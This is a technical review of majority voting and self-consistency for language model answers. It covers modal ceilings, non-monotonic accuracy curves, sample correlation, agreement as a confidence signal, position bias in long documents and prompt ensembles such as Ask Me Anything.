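The software has to recognise equal answers, such as 3/8 and 0.375 in the coin question. Suppose the right answer has 40% of the votes, half written as a fraction and half as a decimal. If the software counts the two forms separately, each gets 20%, and a wrong answer with 30% wins.

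### The modal ceiling

As a majority vote includes more samples, its accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of questions for which the model's most likely (modal) answer is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this limit the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*. It depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings, but not on the number of samples.

The accuracy ceiling of a majority vote can be high. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025) estimated it for 11 open models of up to 32 billion parameters, using at least 80 answers to each problem. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, the ceiling was 90.0% (27 problems) for GPT-OSS-20B and 73.0% for a 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model.

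Changing the temperature may not move the ceiling. Softmax divides every token's score by the same temperature, so the top-scoring token stays on top. If the answer is a single token, such as "yes" or "no", the most probable answer stays the same, and temperature changes only how quickly the vote converges on it. When an answer follows a page of reasoning, its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that lead to it, and temperature can change which answer has the largest sum.

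Gains reported from voting at high temperatures may overstate how much voting helps. In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026), Llama 3.1-8B answered yes or no to whether pairs of questions were duplicates. At a temperature of 0.2, a majority vote over five answers lowered its accuracy by 0.06 points. At 2.0, the vote raised accuracy by 2.57 points, but a single answer was also less accurate at that setting. Much of the gain probably only recovered accuracy lost by raising the temperature.

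### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

As votes are added, the majority's accuracy on each question moves steadily towards its own limit, but a benchmark mixes questions where accuracy rises with questions where it falls. For example, on a benchmark of two-answer questions, the model might be right with probability 0.8 on 60% of the questions and with probability 0.3 on the other 40%.

| Samples | Accuracy on the easier 60% | Accuracy on the harder 40% | Overall |
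| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 63.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 12.6% | 63.0% |
| 25 | 99.96% | 1.7% | 60.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

Accuracy on the easier questions rises quickly at first and then has almost no room to improve. Votes on the harder questions take more samples to settle, because 0.3 is closer to one half than 0.8 is, so accuracy on them keeps falling after the gains on the easier questions have nearly stopped. In Liu's formula, the gain from each extra pair of samples is proportional to 0.36 × 0.16^m and the loss to 0.16 × 0.21^m. The gain is larger at m = 1 and m = 2, but the loss is slightly larger at m = 3, the step from five samples to seven.

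The limit of 60% is the share of easier questions. It equals the accuracy of a single sample only by coincidence, because of the numbers chosen here. "Ceiling" is a slightly misleading name for this limit, since five samples do better than it. A small vote still gets some of the harder questions right by luck, while a large one doesn't.

Chen and colleagues were the first to describe this pattern for language model calls. They had GPT-3.5 answer college mathematics questions from the MMLU exam benchmark and found that accuracy, averaged over 1,000 runs, rose and then fell as the number of calls grew. It rose on the questions that a large vote gets right and fell on those it gets wrong, which made up 58% of the set. The slides for a later version of the work, Chen, Davis and colleagues' *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, show a similar split for MMLU's physics questions, with voting hurting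 accuracy on 47% of them. Chen and colleagues also tracked accuracy on AVERITEC from 2 calls to 1,000. It also rose and fell when another model call filtered the answers before the vote.

They derive the best number of calls for a benchmark with two kinds of question. If a share α of the questions has success probability p₁ (above one half) and the rest have p₂ (below it), then for a curve that rises and then falls the peak is near

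K* = 2 × log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

For the example in the table, the formula gives 5.96, which is between the two best values of 5 and 7. Using the formula requires questions with known answers, and the result applies only to new questions with a similar mix of difficulty.

The accuracy of a single sample is very little help in predicting the accuracy of a large vote, because the effect of voting depends on the mix of questions. Liu constructs several benchmarks on which a single sample is right 75% of the time. If the model always gets three quarters of the questions right and always gets the rest wrong, voting changes nothing. If it always gets two thirds right and has a 25% chance on each of the others, accuracy falls towards 67% as samples are added. If it always gets about half right and has a 51% chance on each of the others, accuracy eventually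 approaches 100%, but so slowly that 25 samples hardly help. With some other mixes, accuracy falls first and then rises above its starting point.

In newer experiments, accuracy seems to fall only rarely as samples are added. Komiyama and colleagues report that voting improves with more samples, with few exceptions, and GPT-OSS-20B improved between 10 and 100 samples on all four of their benchmarks. One plausible reason is that wrong answers scatter more when the answer can be any number than when there are four options. That can't be the only reason, because accuracy on GPQA, which is multiple-choice, rose and fell for Chen and colleagues but only rose for GPT-OSS-20B. A stronger model also has fewer questions on which its most common answer is wrong, so a larger vote lowers accuracy on fewer questions. Even in the worked example, choosing the best number of samples adds only three points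 of accuracy, while the harder questions lower it by forty.

### Coverage and selection

A vote can settle on a wrong answer even when the right one is among the samples. For example, it would discard a right answer that appears only once in a thousand samples. Coverage is the share of questions for which at least one of n samples is right.

Bay and Yearick separate coverage from selection, which is the task of returning one answer without knowing which sample is right. They measured both on answers that other researchers released. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they used up to 10,000 samples per problem from Brown and colleagues (2024). For MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, they used 256 samples per problem from a very small model.

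| Benchmark and model | One sample | Majority vote | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 27% | 45% | 88% |

These are old models, and a current one would score much higher on both tests. The gaps between the columns are more informative than the scores themselves. On MATH-500, voting raised accuracy 18 points above that of a single sample, but it stopped improving at about 64 samples. For another 43% of the questions, the right answer was among the samples but wasn't the most common.

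More than half of the problems the vote got right there depended on errors being scattered. The right answer had an outright majority on only 20% of the problems. On another 25%, it won with less than half of the votes because the wrong votes were split among different answers.

Some of the successes behind 100% coverage may be lucky guesses that followed bad reasoning, because with 10,000 samples, an answer that the model gives once in 2,000 tries has a 99.3% chance of appearing at least once. On yes-or-no questions, coverage means almost nothing, since random guessing would soon reach 100% too. Where the answer is hard to guess, coverage shows the share of questions that a perfect verifier could get right using the samples. A verifier is a check that tells right answers from wrong ones without counting votes.

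Coverage also grows more slowly than the average success rate suggests. If the model had a 27% chance of solving each MATH-500 problem, ten samples would cover 96% of them. In fact, 256 samples covered only 88%, because the model's chance on some problems was close to zero. Bay and Yearick prove that when difficulty varies between questions, coverage is always lower than 1 − (1 − s)^n, where s is the average success rate and n is the number of samples. If the success rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for values between 0 and 1, the share of uncovered questions falls as a power of n instead of exponentially. Each time that share is halved, the number of samples has to grow by the same factor.

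Bay and Yearick advise stopping after a few dozen samples when voting without a verifier. They tie the stopping point to the effective number of answers, 1/Σp², where p is the probability of each answer. Ten equally likely answers give 10, and the median on MATH-500 was about 13. This number is a rough guide, but it can fail badly on close questions, where the modal answer's lead is a better guide than the number of competing answers. For example, two answers at 51% and 49% give an effective number of about 2, yet a vote between them needs thousands of samples to settle.

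They also predict that making the answers more varied, for instance by changing the prompt, would raise the point where voting levels off. They describe an experiment to test this but haven't run it.

### Are repeated samples correlated?

Bay and Yearick compare the samples for one question to members of one household in a survey, who tend to resemble each other. However, samples from one prompt do not influence each other, and a vote of 100 samples is not equivalent to a vote of two or three.

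In the worked benchmark, the probability that two samples on a randomly chosen question are both right is 0.6 × 0.8² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.42. If the samples were independent, it would be 0.6² = 0.36. The probability is higher because a right first answer is evidence that the question is one of the easier ones. Once the question is known, the samples are independent, so the probability that both are right is 0.8² on an easier question and 0.3² on a harder one.

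Measurements suggest that separate calls on the same problem are independent. The MATH-500 logs contain five separate sessions for each problem, and Bay and Yearick estimated the correlation within a problem at about 0.0007. Across all problems it was about 0.40, almost entirely because some were harder than others. Independence can fail in practice if calls share hidden state on the server, or if one call's output becomes part of another's prompt.

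The correlation across questions does matter for measuring accuracy. Let Y_i be 1 if sample i is right and 0 if it is wrong, let s be the average accuracy, and let ρ be the correlation between two samples of the same randomly chosen question. Each Y_i has variance s(1 − s), and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρs(1 − s). Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average:

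Var(Ȳ) = [s(1 − s)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

An average of N fully independent observations would have variance s(1 − s)/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of samples,

N = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which approaches 1/ρ as n grows. The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish made it standard in the 1960s.

In the worked benchmark, the success probabilities have a variance of 0.06 and s(1 − s) is 0.24, so ρ = 0.25. When estimating the benchmark's accuracy, 25 samples of one question therefore give as much information as 25/7, or about 3.6, independent observations, and more samples can never raise that number above 4. With 2,500 calls, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is 2.6 points if they are split into 25 samples on each of 100 questions, but 1.0 point if each call goes to a different question. On the GSM8K and MATH logs, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61, so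 even 10,000 samples of one problem were equivalent to only about two independent observations.

This applies when the questions are a sample from a larger pool. If the goal is only to measure a prompt on those same 100 questions, differences in their difficulty no longer add random error, and sampling each question 25 times lowers the standard error to 0.85 points. Repeated samples are also necessary for measuring how consistent a model is. Nowak's error bound for that measurement is smallest when 10,000 calls are divided among about 63 questions, with 160 repeats each.

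None of this determines whether a vote is right. On an easier question in the worked benchmark, a vote over 25 samples is right 99.96% of the time, more often than a vote over 3.6 independent samples could be. Two benchmarks can even have the same average accuracy and the same ρ but opposite results from voting. For example, suppose accuracy is 60% and ρ is 0.25 because the model always gets 24% of the questions right, always gets 4% wrong, and has a probability just above one half of getting each of the other 72% right. A large enough vote then reaches 96% accuracy. If the probability on that 72% is instead just below one half, with tiny adjustments elsewhere to keep the averages the same, the limits that Liu derives put the vote's accuracy at 24%.

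Two samples per question give some information about how small votes will perform. Liu shows that on two-answer questions, three votes are certain to beat one on average if pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong answers. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the worked benchmark the figures are 36% and 22%, which don't meet it, but three votes still help. Three votes also can't change accuracy by more than half the rate at which two samples disagree. When Qwen2.5-7B judged whether a sentence answered a question, at a temperature of 0.2, its two answers disagreed on only about 0.6% of the items, so three votes could change its accuracy by at most about 0.3 percentage points.

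### Averaging numerical answers

An average of numerical answers converges on the mean of the model's distribution instead of its most common value. Let t be the true value, and let the samples have mean μ and variance σ². The error of the average splits into a fixed part, μ − t, and a random part, the distance between the average and μ. The random part has a mean of zero, so when the error is squared the cross term vanishes on average. This leaves

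expected squared error = (μ − t)² + σ²/n

Extra samples couldn't reduce the first term, the squared bias, in the pain example. Suppose the true value is 100 and the model's estimates have a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 20. The typical error, measured as the square root of this expression, is 22.4 for one sample, 14.1 for four, 11.2 for 16 and 10.2 for 100. It can't go below 10, so most of the possible improvement comes from the first dozen or so samples.

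By this measure, more samples never make an average worse, but they can make a vote worse. The difference comes partly from how the error is scored. Suppose an estimate counts as right only if it is within 5 of the true value, and the estimates follow a normal distribution. A single sample is right 17% of the time, by luck. An average of 100 samples is right only 0.6% of the time, because it nearly always falls close to 110, outside the accepted range. Under a pass-or-fail score, more samples can therefore make a biased average fail more often, just as they can with a vote that favors a wrong answer.

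The mean is also sensitive to occasional wild answers. If nine samples are 100 and a tenth is 1,000 because of a misplaced decimal point, the mean is 190 and the median is still 100. The median converges on the middle of the model's distribution, so it protects against rare errors but not against a bias that most samples share.

A user cannot detect such a bias from the samples alone. From 100 samples, they could correctly calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 106 to 114. That interval estimates the model's mean answer, and the true value of 100 is well outside it.

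## Voting over repeated answers to one prompt

Self-consistency applies majority voting to questions that take several steps of reasoning. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it on the hypothesis that different lines of correct reasoning tend to agree on an answer more often than mistaken ones do. Voting helped every model tested in the paper. It is less reliable on hard multiple-choice questions and long documents, where many samples often contain the same mistake.

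### From sampled reasoning to a count

The procedure starts with a prompt that gets the model to write out its reasoning. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues put eight solved problems before the question, each showing its working, then the words "The answer is" and the result. The software samples this prompt many times, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 in their tests, so that the samples can follow different lines of reasoning. A parser takes the first number after "The answer is" from each sample. The software then converts equal answers to the same form, counts them and returns the most frequent one.

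Some samples contain no usable answer, and how the software treats them can affect the results. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) left out responses that matched none of the options on multiple-choice tests. Including them made one model seem to give 20 different answers on a four-option test. The software also needs a rule for ties. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found ties in 7.5% of 50-sample votes on AIME, where the answer can be any of a thousand numbers, but in only 0.8% on the four-option GPQA.

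Every sample gets one vote, regardless of the probability the model assigned it. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the sample's text, adjusted for length. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM scored 74.1% with the weights and 74.4% without them, because the model assigned similar probabilities to all its samples.

### How the gain has changed

Voting over 40 samples added almost 18 points to the 56.5% that PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, had scored on GSM8K. The baseline was a single answer, built by choosing the top-scoring token at each step, and took about a fortieth of the computing. The best version of GPT-3 rose from 60.1% to 78.0%, and UL2, a much weaker model, rose from 4.1% to 7.3%. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of four words, UL2 scored 0% with and without voting, because it produced practically no right answers to count.

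Gains on the usual benchmarks are now much smaller. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 models. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, voting over 20 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy by 0.4 points. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. Token use, and therefore cost, grew almost in proportion to the number of samples.

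Flash-Lite also got slightly worse on MATH-500 beyond 15 samples, and Loo takes this as evidence that extra samples add noise. That is hard to tell from this experiment because it used only 250 questions for Flash-Lite, so a single question changes the score by 0.4 points. The experiment also used another model call, instead of a plain count, to pick the most consistent answer from the samples, and that call may have made some of the mistakes.

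Voting removed 41% of PaLM's errors on GSM8K and 80% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's on MATH-500, though Gemini made only a handful. The small gains therefore don't mean that voting has become worse at correcting errors. A score of 98% leaves few points to add. Whether those points are worth 15 times the tokens depends on how serious an error would be.

Voting can still raise accuracy on harder tests. Going from one sample to eight raised the accuracy of Althoubi's four open reasoning models by an average of 9.2 points on AIME and 5.3 points on GPQA. But the gain isn't guaranteed. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), a vote over three samples cost about three times as much as one answer and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on GPQA and 0.2 on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Drops of that size after only three samples may be due to chance.

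The first samples bring most of the improvement. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes the vote's error as a power law in the number of samples. A plausible reason is that questions where the two most common answers are nearly tied need many more samples to settle. If the gaps between those two answers are spread evenly near zero across questions, halving the share of unsettled questions takes four times as many samples.

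### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This makes them more accurate, but it might also make their errors more alike. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't settle this, because the two usually differ in training as well. Althoubi instead ran two open Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, so the learned parameters were identical in both conditions. Althoubi also tested four models from the Olmo-3 and Gemma-3 families to check whether the pattern went beyond Qwen3. Each of the eight set-ups answered 1,171 questions eight times, giving 74,944 samples, half of them from the Qwen3 comparison.

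The main measure is the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)), summed over the wrong answers a

Suppose six of eight samples are wrong, four giving 12 and two giving 15. Then C = (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or about 0.47. C would be 1 if all six gave the same answer and 0 if all six gave different answers. Althoubi averaged the index over questions with at least two wrong samples.

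The table shows this average and the share of questions at risk, meaning those on which fewer than half of the usable samples were right. AMC, like AIME, contains competition math problems, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question.

| Benchmark and model size | Collision index, reasoning on | Collision index, reasoning off | At risk, reasoning on | At risk, reasoning off |
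| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500, 8B | 0.509 | 0.379 | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| MATH-500, 32B | 0.487 | 0.297 | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| AIME, 8B | 0.263 | 0.141 | 17.0% | 79.8% |
| AIME, 32B | 0.193 | 0.096 | 13.9% | 78.7% |
| AMC, 8B | 0.253 | 0.218 | 6.0% | 30.5% |
| AMC, 32B | 0.594 | 0.163 | 4.8% | 31.4% |
| GPQA, 8B | 0.771 | 0.650 | 33.9% | 47.0% |
| GPQA, 32B | 0.744 | 0.609 | 27.3% | 38.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 0.748 | 0.601 | 15.0% | 21.4% |
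| MMLU-Pro, 32B | 0.771 | 0.590 | 11.4% | 18.6% |

With reasoning on, wrong answers matched more often in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of an increase in all ten would be 1 in 1,024. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because both models belong to the same family and answered the same questions. Only six of the ten differences are statistically clear on their own.

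The comparison also has a selection problem. The 8B model made two or more errors on 25 MATH-500 questions with reasoning on, compared with 117 with reasoning off. Those 25 are probably harder, and harder questions may have more tempting wrong answers. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions with at least two errors in each condition. The index rose in all nine comparisons with enough questions left, by a median of 0.124, compared with 0.133 without this restriction. This is the best evidence that reasoning itself concentrates errors. The number of different answers also fell, from 522 to 339 for the 8B model on MATH-500, but this is weaker evidence because a model that makes fewer errors will also produce fewer different wrong answers.

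More matching errors should make voting less useful, since wrong votes that used to be spread across different answers now go to the same one. But reasoning also reduced the average share of questions where this can matter from 36.9% to 13.6%. On questions that a model mostly got right, the vote was almost never wrong.

Voting seems to help reasoning models less in raw points. Taking eight samples instead of one added 1.1 points on MATH-500 for the four set-ups with reasoning and 3.5 points for the four without. But the reasoning models had about a third as much room to improve, and both groups gained almost exactly a quarter of the points available to them. Althoubi concludes that the smaller gain and the smaller room to improve roughly cancel. That fits MATH-500, but on the other four benchmarks the reasoning models gained 16.3% of the available points and the others only 9.1%, so the two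 effects don't seem to cancel there.

There is weaker evidence that concentrated errors hurt the vote than that errors are concentrated. On questions where at least one but fewer than half of the samples were right, the vote chose the right answer 9.8% of the time with reasoning and 14.4% without. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Giving more weight to confident samples didn't improve the vote.

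On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B without reasoning scored 84.4% with one sample and 89.4% when voting over eight, which took about 9,600 tokens per question. With reasoning, a single sample scored 94.8% and took about 5,300 tokens. Longer reasoning was therefore a better use of tokens than voting over short answers, and the same was true for the 32B model.

### What agreement says about an answer

A vote gives both an answer and the share of samples that support it. People often treat this share as a measure of confidence, for instance to decide which answers a person should check. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this measure on 265,000 samples that 53 graduate students collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples for each question. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the cases, and the answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

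GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong in about 52% of all GPQA cases, so the error rate was only four percentage points lower when agreement was high. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave less consistent answers but was slightly more accurate. Across all the models, prompts and benchmarks in the study, the rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority was only 0.20 to 0.59.

Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content under every order for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. A model that tends to pick a certain letter can be very consistent even if its answers don't depend on the question.

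These data have several weaknesses. The students wrote their own prompts and didn't record which version of each model they used. Ding reran 48 questions with known versions, and GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini's but no more accurate. The sample was too small to confirm the weaker correlation. Some GPQA questions may also have wrong answer keys. The GPT-4.1 prompts didn't include an instruction to reason step by step, so the method wasn't quite self-consistency. When the students asked GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step, the share of errors among its high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%. In a small check on newer Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 questions, that share was 36% for Opus 4.7 and 20% for Sonnet 4.6.

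Zhang and colleagues reanalysed Ding's data to see how much of the samples' agreement on wrong answers arises because each question tends to draw a particular wrong answer. They estimated these tendencies from other runs of the same question, used them to simulate independent votes, and compared the resulting agreement with the real data. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. Differences between the students' runs could account for the rest. In a controlled test of five open models, independent votes reproduced nearly all of the agreement. So samples can agree on a wrong answer without any link between them, but the analysis doesn't explain why the model tends to give that particular answer.

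Disagreement between samples can't reveal an error that every sample repeats. Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the score was 0.88 for errors that varied between samples and 0.46 for errors that all the samples repeated. The low score follows partly from the definition, because unanimous errors have the lowest possible entropy. But a classifier that used the model's internal states instead of repeated samples also scored lower on the repeated errors, at 0.79 compared with 0.92 for the errors that varied.

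Agreement is a much better guide in mathematics. In Althoubi's data it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.96 on MATH-500 for the Qwen3 models. On GPQA, the eight set-ups ranged from 0.61 to 0.80. Lucky guesses explain part of the gap. If a model has accuracy a on questions where a blind guess succeeds with probability c, and it either knows an answer or guesses evenly, the share of questions it knows is

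K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Gemma-3-12B had an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA, where the chance of guessing correctly (c) is 0.25. This implies that it knew the answers to only 18% of the questions (K = 0.18) and that about 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses. Nothing in the model's output can distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so no signal based on that output can have an AUROC above 0.735 for this model. Agreement achieved 0.605.

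### Can a user tell which questions a vote will harm?

The sampled answers alone don't show whether voting will help or hurt on a given question. Suppose that on each of two questions, 70% of the sampled answers are A and 30% are B, but the correct answer is A on the first and B on the second. Voting helps on the first question and hurts on the second, even though the samples are split the same way. Predicting when voting will hurt requires other information, such as the reasoning in the samples or how agreement has related to accuracy on similar questions.

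*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested voting on GPQA with 64 samples per question from two small models. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because many of the losses were small. If a model is right 10% of the time on a question, a large vote can lower its accuracy there by at most 10 points, but if it is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are spread across the other options, the vote can raise its accuracy by 60 points.

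The 56.6% is therefore less dramatic than it sounds. Qwen's vote was wrong on 63% of the questions, and a single sample would probably have been wrong on most of those too. Llama was barely better than guessing, so its result is weak evidence about capable models.

If a user knew the best number of samples for each question, Qwen's accuracy would be perhaps 10 to 12 points higher than with one sample. Bahuguna tried to get part of this gain with a rule that draws eight samples, accepts their most common answer if at least 75% agree, and otherwise takes a vote over 64. The rule scored 36.8%, practically the same as always using 64 samples. This is to be expected, because when eight samples mostly agree, 64 will usually give the same answer. Such a rule saves samples but can't reject a wrong answer that most samples agree on.

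Agreement carried some information for Qwen, whose most common answer was right on 52.5% of the questions with at least 75% agreement and on about 30% of the others. It carried no information for Llama. Althoubi attributes this failure to errors becoming concentrated when models reason. That can't be the full explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model.

Another possible warning is the model's uncertainty about each token. The average over a whole sample mainly measured how predictable the prose was, because only one of about 600 tokens was the answer. Bahuguna then compared the probability of the chosen answer letter with that of the next most likely letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the chosen letter was typically hundreds of millions of times more likely. The reasoning apparently settles the choice before the model writes the letter.

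Across the whole benchmark, right answers had a large margin slightly more often than wrong ones (82% against 76%), but there was no detectable difference among samples for the same question. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, found much the same for the probability of the entire text, in models of up to about 8 billion parameters. More probable answers were often more accurate across questions, but probability was a poor guide to which of several answers to one question was right. These signals can help a user choose which questions to check, but they don't help much in choosing among answers to the same question.

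The reasoning may hold more information. Bahuguna cites an experiment in which Iwase and colleagues (2026) cut off samples partway and had the model finish them again. Samples that had reached the right answer were more likely to reach it a second time. This held for all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, with AUROC scores from 0.54 to 0.80, so the signal ranges from slightly better than chance to fairly good.

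Drawing more samples from the same model can also help users spot answers they should distrust, at least in mathematics. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open reasoning models 150 recent competition problems, and a vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time. They then drew eight more responses and replaced the answer if at least five of them agreed on a different one. Five or more rarely agreed on a different answer, and seven or more never did. But when the original vote was wrong, the new responses most often failed to agree on any answer. A user could treat that disagreement as a reason to distrust the original answer, but it doesn't provide a better one. The right answer appeared among the original 16 samples in only 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong.

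### Long documents

Models often use some parts of a long prompt more than others, and every copy given the same prompt has the same bias, so voting may not correct it. *Self-Consistency Falls Short!* (Byerly and Khashabi, 2024) tested eight models, including GPT-4o, on seven tasks with documents that averaged between 3,600 and 18,400 words. Combining eight samples brought a statistically clear improvement in only 3 of the 56 model-task pairs.

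Six of the seven tasks had free-text answers, so GPT-4o chose the best of the eight samples in place of a vote. The samples came from a temperature of 1.0 and the single answer used for comparison came from temperature zero, so the higher temperature may have caused some of the losses. The seventh task, QuALITY, used a majority vote on multiple-choice questions about long texts. No model clearly improved on it. GPT-4o lost about one point, and Llama-3.1-8B lost between 4 and 8.

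Byerly and Khashabi showed the bias more directly in a second experiment. They gave models a question and up to 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. When models had to identify the right document and it was the last of 30, all eight samples were wrong in nearly 60% of cases. Voting cannot correct such cases, and drawing more samples made the results on this task worse. Putting the question before or after the documents changed accuracy by up to 20 points, but accuracy still fell sharply when the right document came late. The models are from 2024, so current ones may do much better with documents of this length.

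All eight samples had the documents in the same order. If each copy got them in a different order, the right document would come early for some copies and late for others, so the bias would no longer affect every vote in the same way. Byerly and Khashabi suggest looking for position-aware ways to combine answers, but they didn't test varying the order.

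## Voting over answers to differently worded prompts

A prompt ensemble gives each copy of the model a different prompt, for example by reordering the documents or changing the instruction, role or solved examples. A vote over the copies' answers can correct errors specific to one phrasing, and the user doesn't have to find the best prompt. However, some of the votes come from worse prompts.

### When a new wording helps

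When several prompts contribute equal numbers of votes, a large vote converges on the answer with the highest average probability across the prompts. That answer may not be the most likely one under any single prompt. The ensemble's accuracy with many votes (its modal ceiling) can therefore be higher or lower than that of the individual prompts.

Suppose a benchmark of two-answer questions has three groups of equal size, and a user has three prompts, A, B and C. Each prompt gives the right answer 80% of the time on two of the groups and 30% of the time on the third, which is a different group for each prompt. In an even mix of the prompts, the chance of a right answer averages (80 + 80 + 30)/3, or 63.3%, on every question. A large enough vote over the mix gets every question right, while a large vote from any one prompt gets only two thirds of them right.

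Now suppose B and C are worse than A by the same number of points on every question. The table shows how often the vote is right.

| Source of the votes | Nine votes | No limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt A alone | 69% | 67% |
| A, B and C, equally good | 83% | 100% |
| A, B and C, with B and C 15 points worse | 60% | 100% |
| A, B and C, with B and C 25 points worse | 41% | 0% |

In the third row, the mix's ceiling is 100%, but it is still less accurate than prompt A at nine votes. The right answer's average probability is only 53.3%, and it takes many votes to reliably detect such a small lead. If all three prompts were weak on the same group, mixing them would not raise the ceiling. A new wording is therefore worth adding only if the accuracy it gains where the others fail makes up for the accuracy it loses elsewhere.

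Real prompts seem to follow the same pattern. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) combined the probability distributions of two prompts instead of counting votes. The gains came mainly on questions where both prompts did moderately well, not where one was much better than the other. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) tested votes over prompt wordings for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On difficult images, a vote over 22 wordings was often less accurate than a vote over fewer. CLIP isn't a language model in the usual sense, so this is only indirect evidence that using every available prompt can reduce accuracy.

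### Ask Me Anything

In *Ask Me Anything*, Arora, Narayan and colleagues (2022) introduced an early and influential method that focused mostly on improving the prompts before combining their answers. They first tested a plain vote, giving GPT-Neo, an open model with 6 billion parameters, five prompts in the format that GPT-3's developers had used, each with different solved examples. The vote scored 2.2 points higher than the average prompt on CB and 2 points lower on RTE, two tests of whether a statement follows from a text.

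Their method first turns the input into a question. Given the claim "John went to the park", one prompt has the model write a question such as "Did John go to the park?", and a second prompt has it answer that question from the text. The researchers call this pair of prompts a chain. They vary the examples and the type of question to make three to six chains per task, and each chain's answer counts as one vote.

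The votes then get weights, which the method estimates without any right answers. The simplest case shows how that is possible. Suppose three prompts answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies p₁, p₂ and p₃, each equally accurate on both answers, and their errors are independent. Let m₁₂ be the share of questions on which the first two agree minus the share on which they disagree. Then m₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1), and likewise for the other pairs, so

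(2p₁ − 1)² = m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃

If the three values are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, the right-hand side is 0.64 and p₁ is 0.9, assuming the prompt is better than chance. The calculation goes wrong when two prompts make the same mistakes, because their agreement then looks like accuracy. Arora and colleagues therefore also estimate which prompts depend on each other, but no such method can detect an error that all the prompts share.

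Different prompts tended to get the same questions wrong. The researchers measured this overlap by dividing the number of questions that two prompts both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. If two prompts with 60% accuracy made errors independently, the overlap would be 0.16/0.64, or 25%. The measured overlap was 42% when only the examples changed and 40% when the template changed too. Some of the overlap arises because certain questions are harder for any prompt, but changing the template did little to reduce it.

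GPT-Neo's average score over 20 benchmarks was 48.3 with three solved examples in the usual format, 59.7 with an average chain and 63.8 with the votes combined. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, averaged 63.0. Most of GPT-Neo's improvement came from the change in format. The 4-point gain from combining somewhat overstates its benefit, because chains could abstain on some tasks, which lowered their average score. Without the two tasks named as examples of this, combining added about 2.5 points.

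The weights did at least as well as a plain majority vote on 16 of the 20 benchmarks, with a largest gain of 8.7 points and a largest loss of 1.0. However, these results compare the combination with the average chain, not with the best chain sampled the same number of times.

### Building prompts from hard examples

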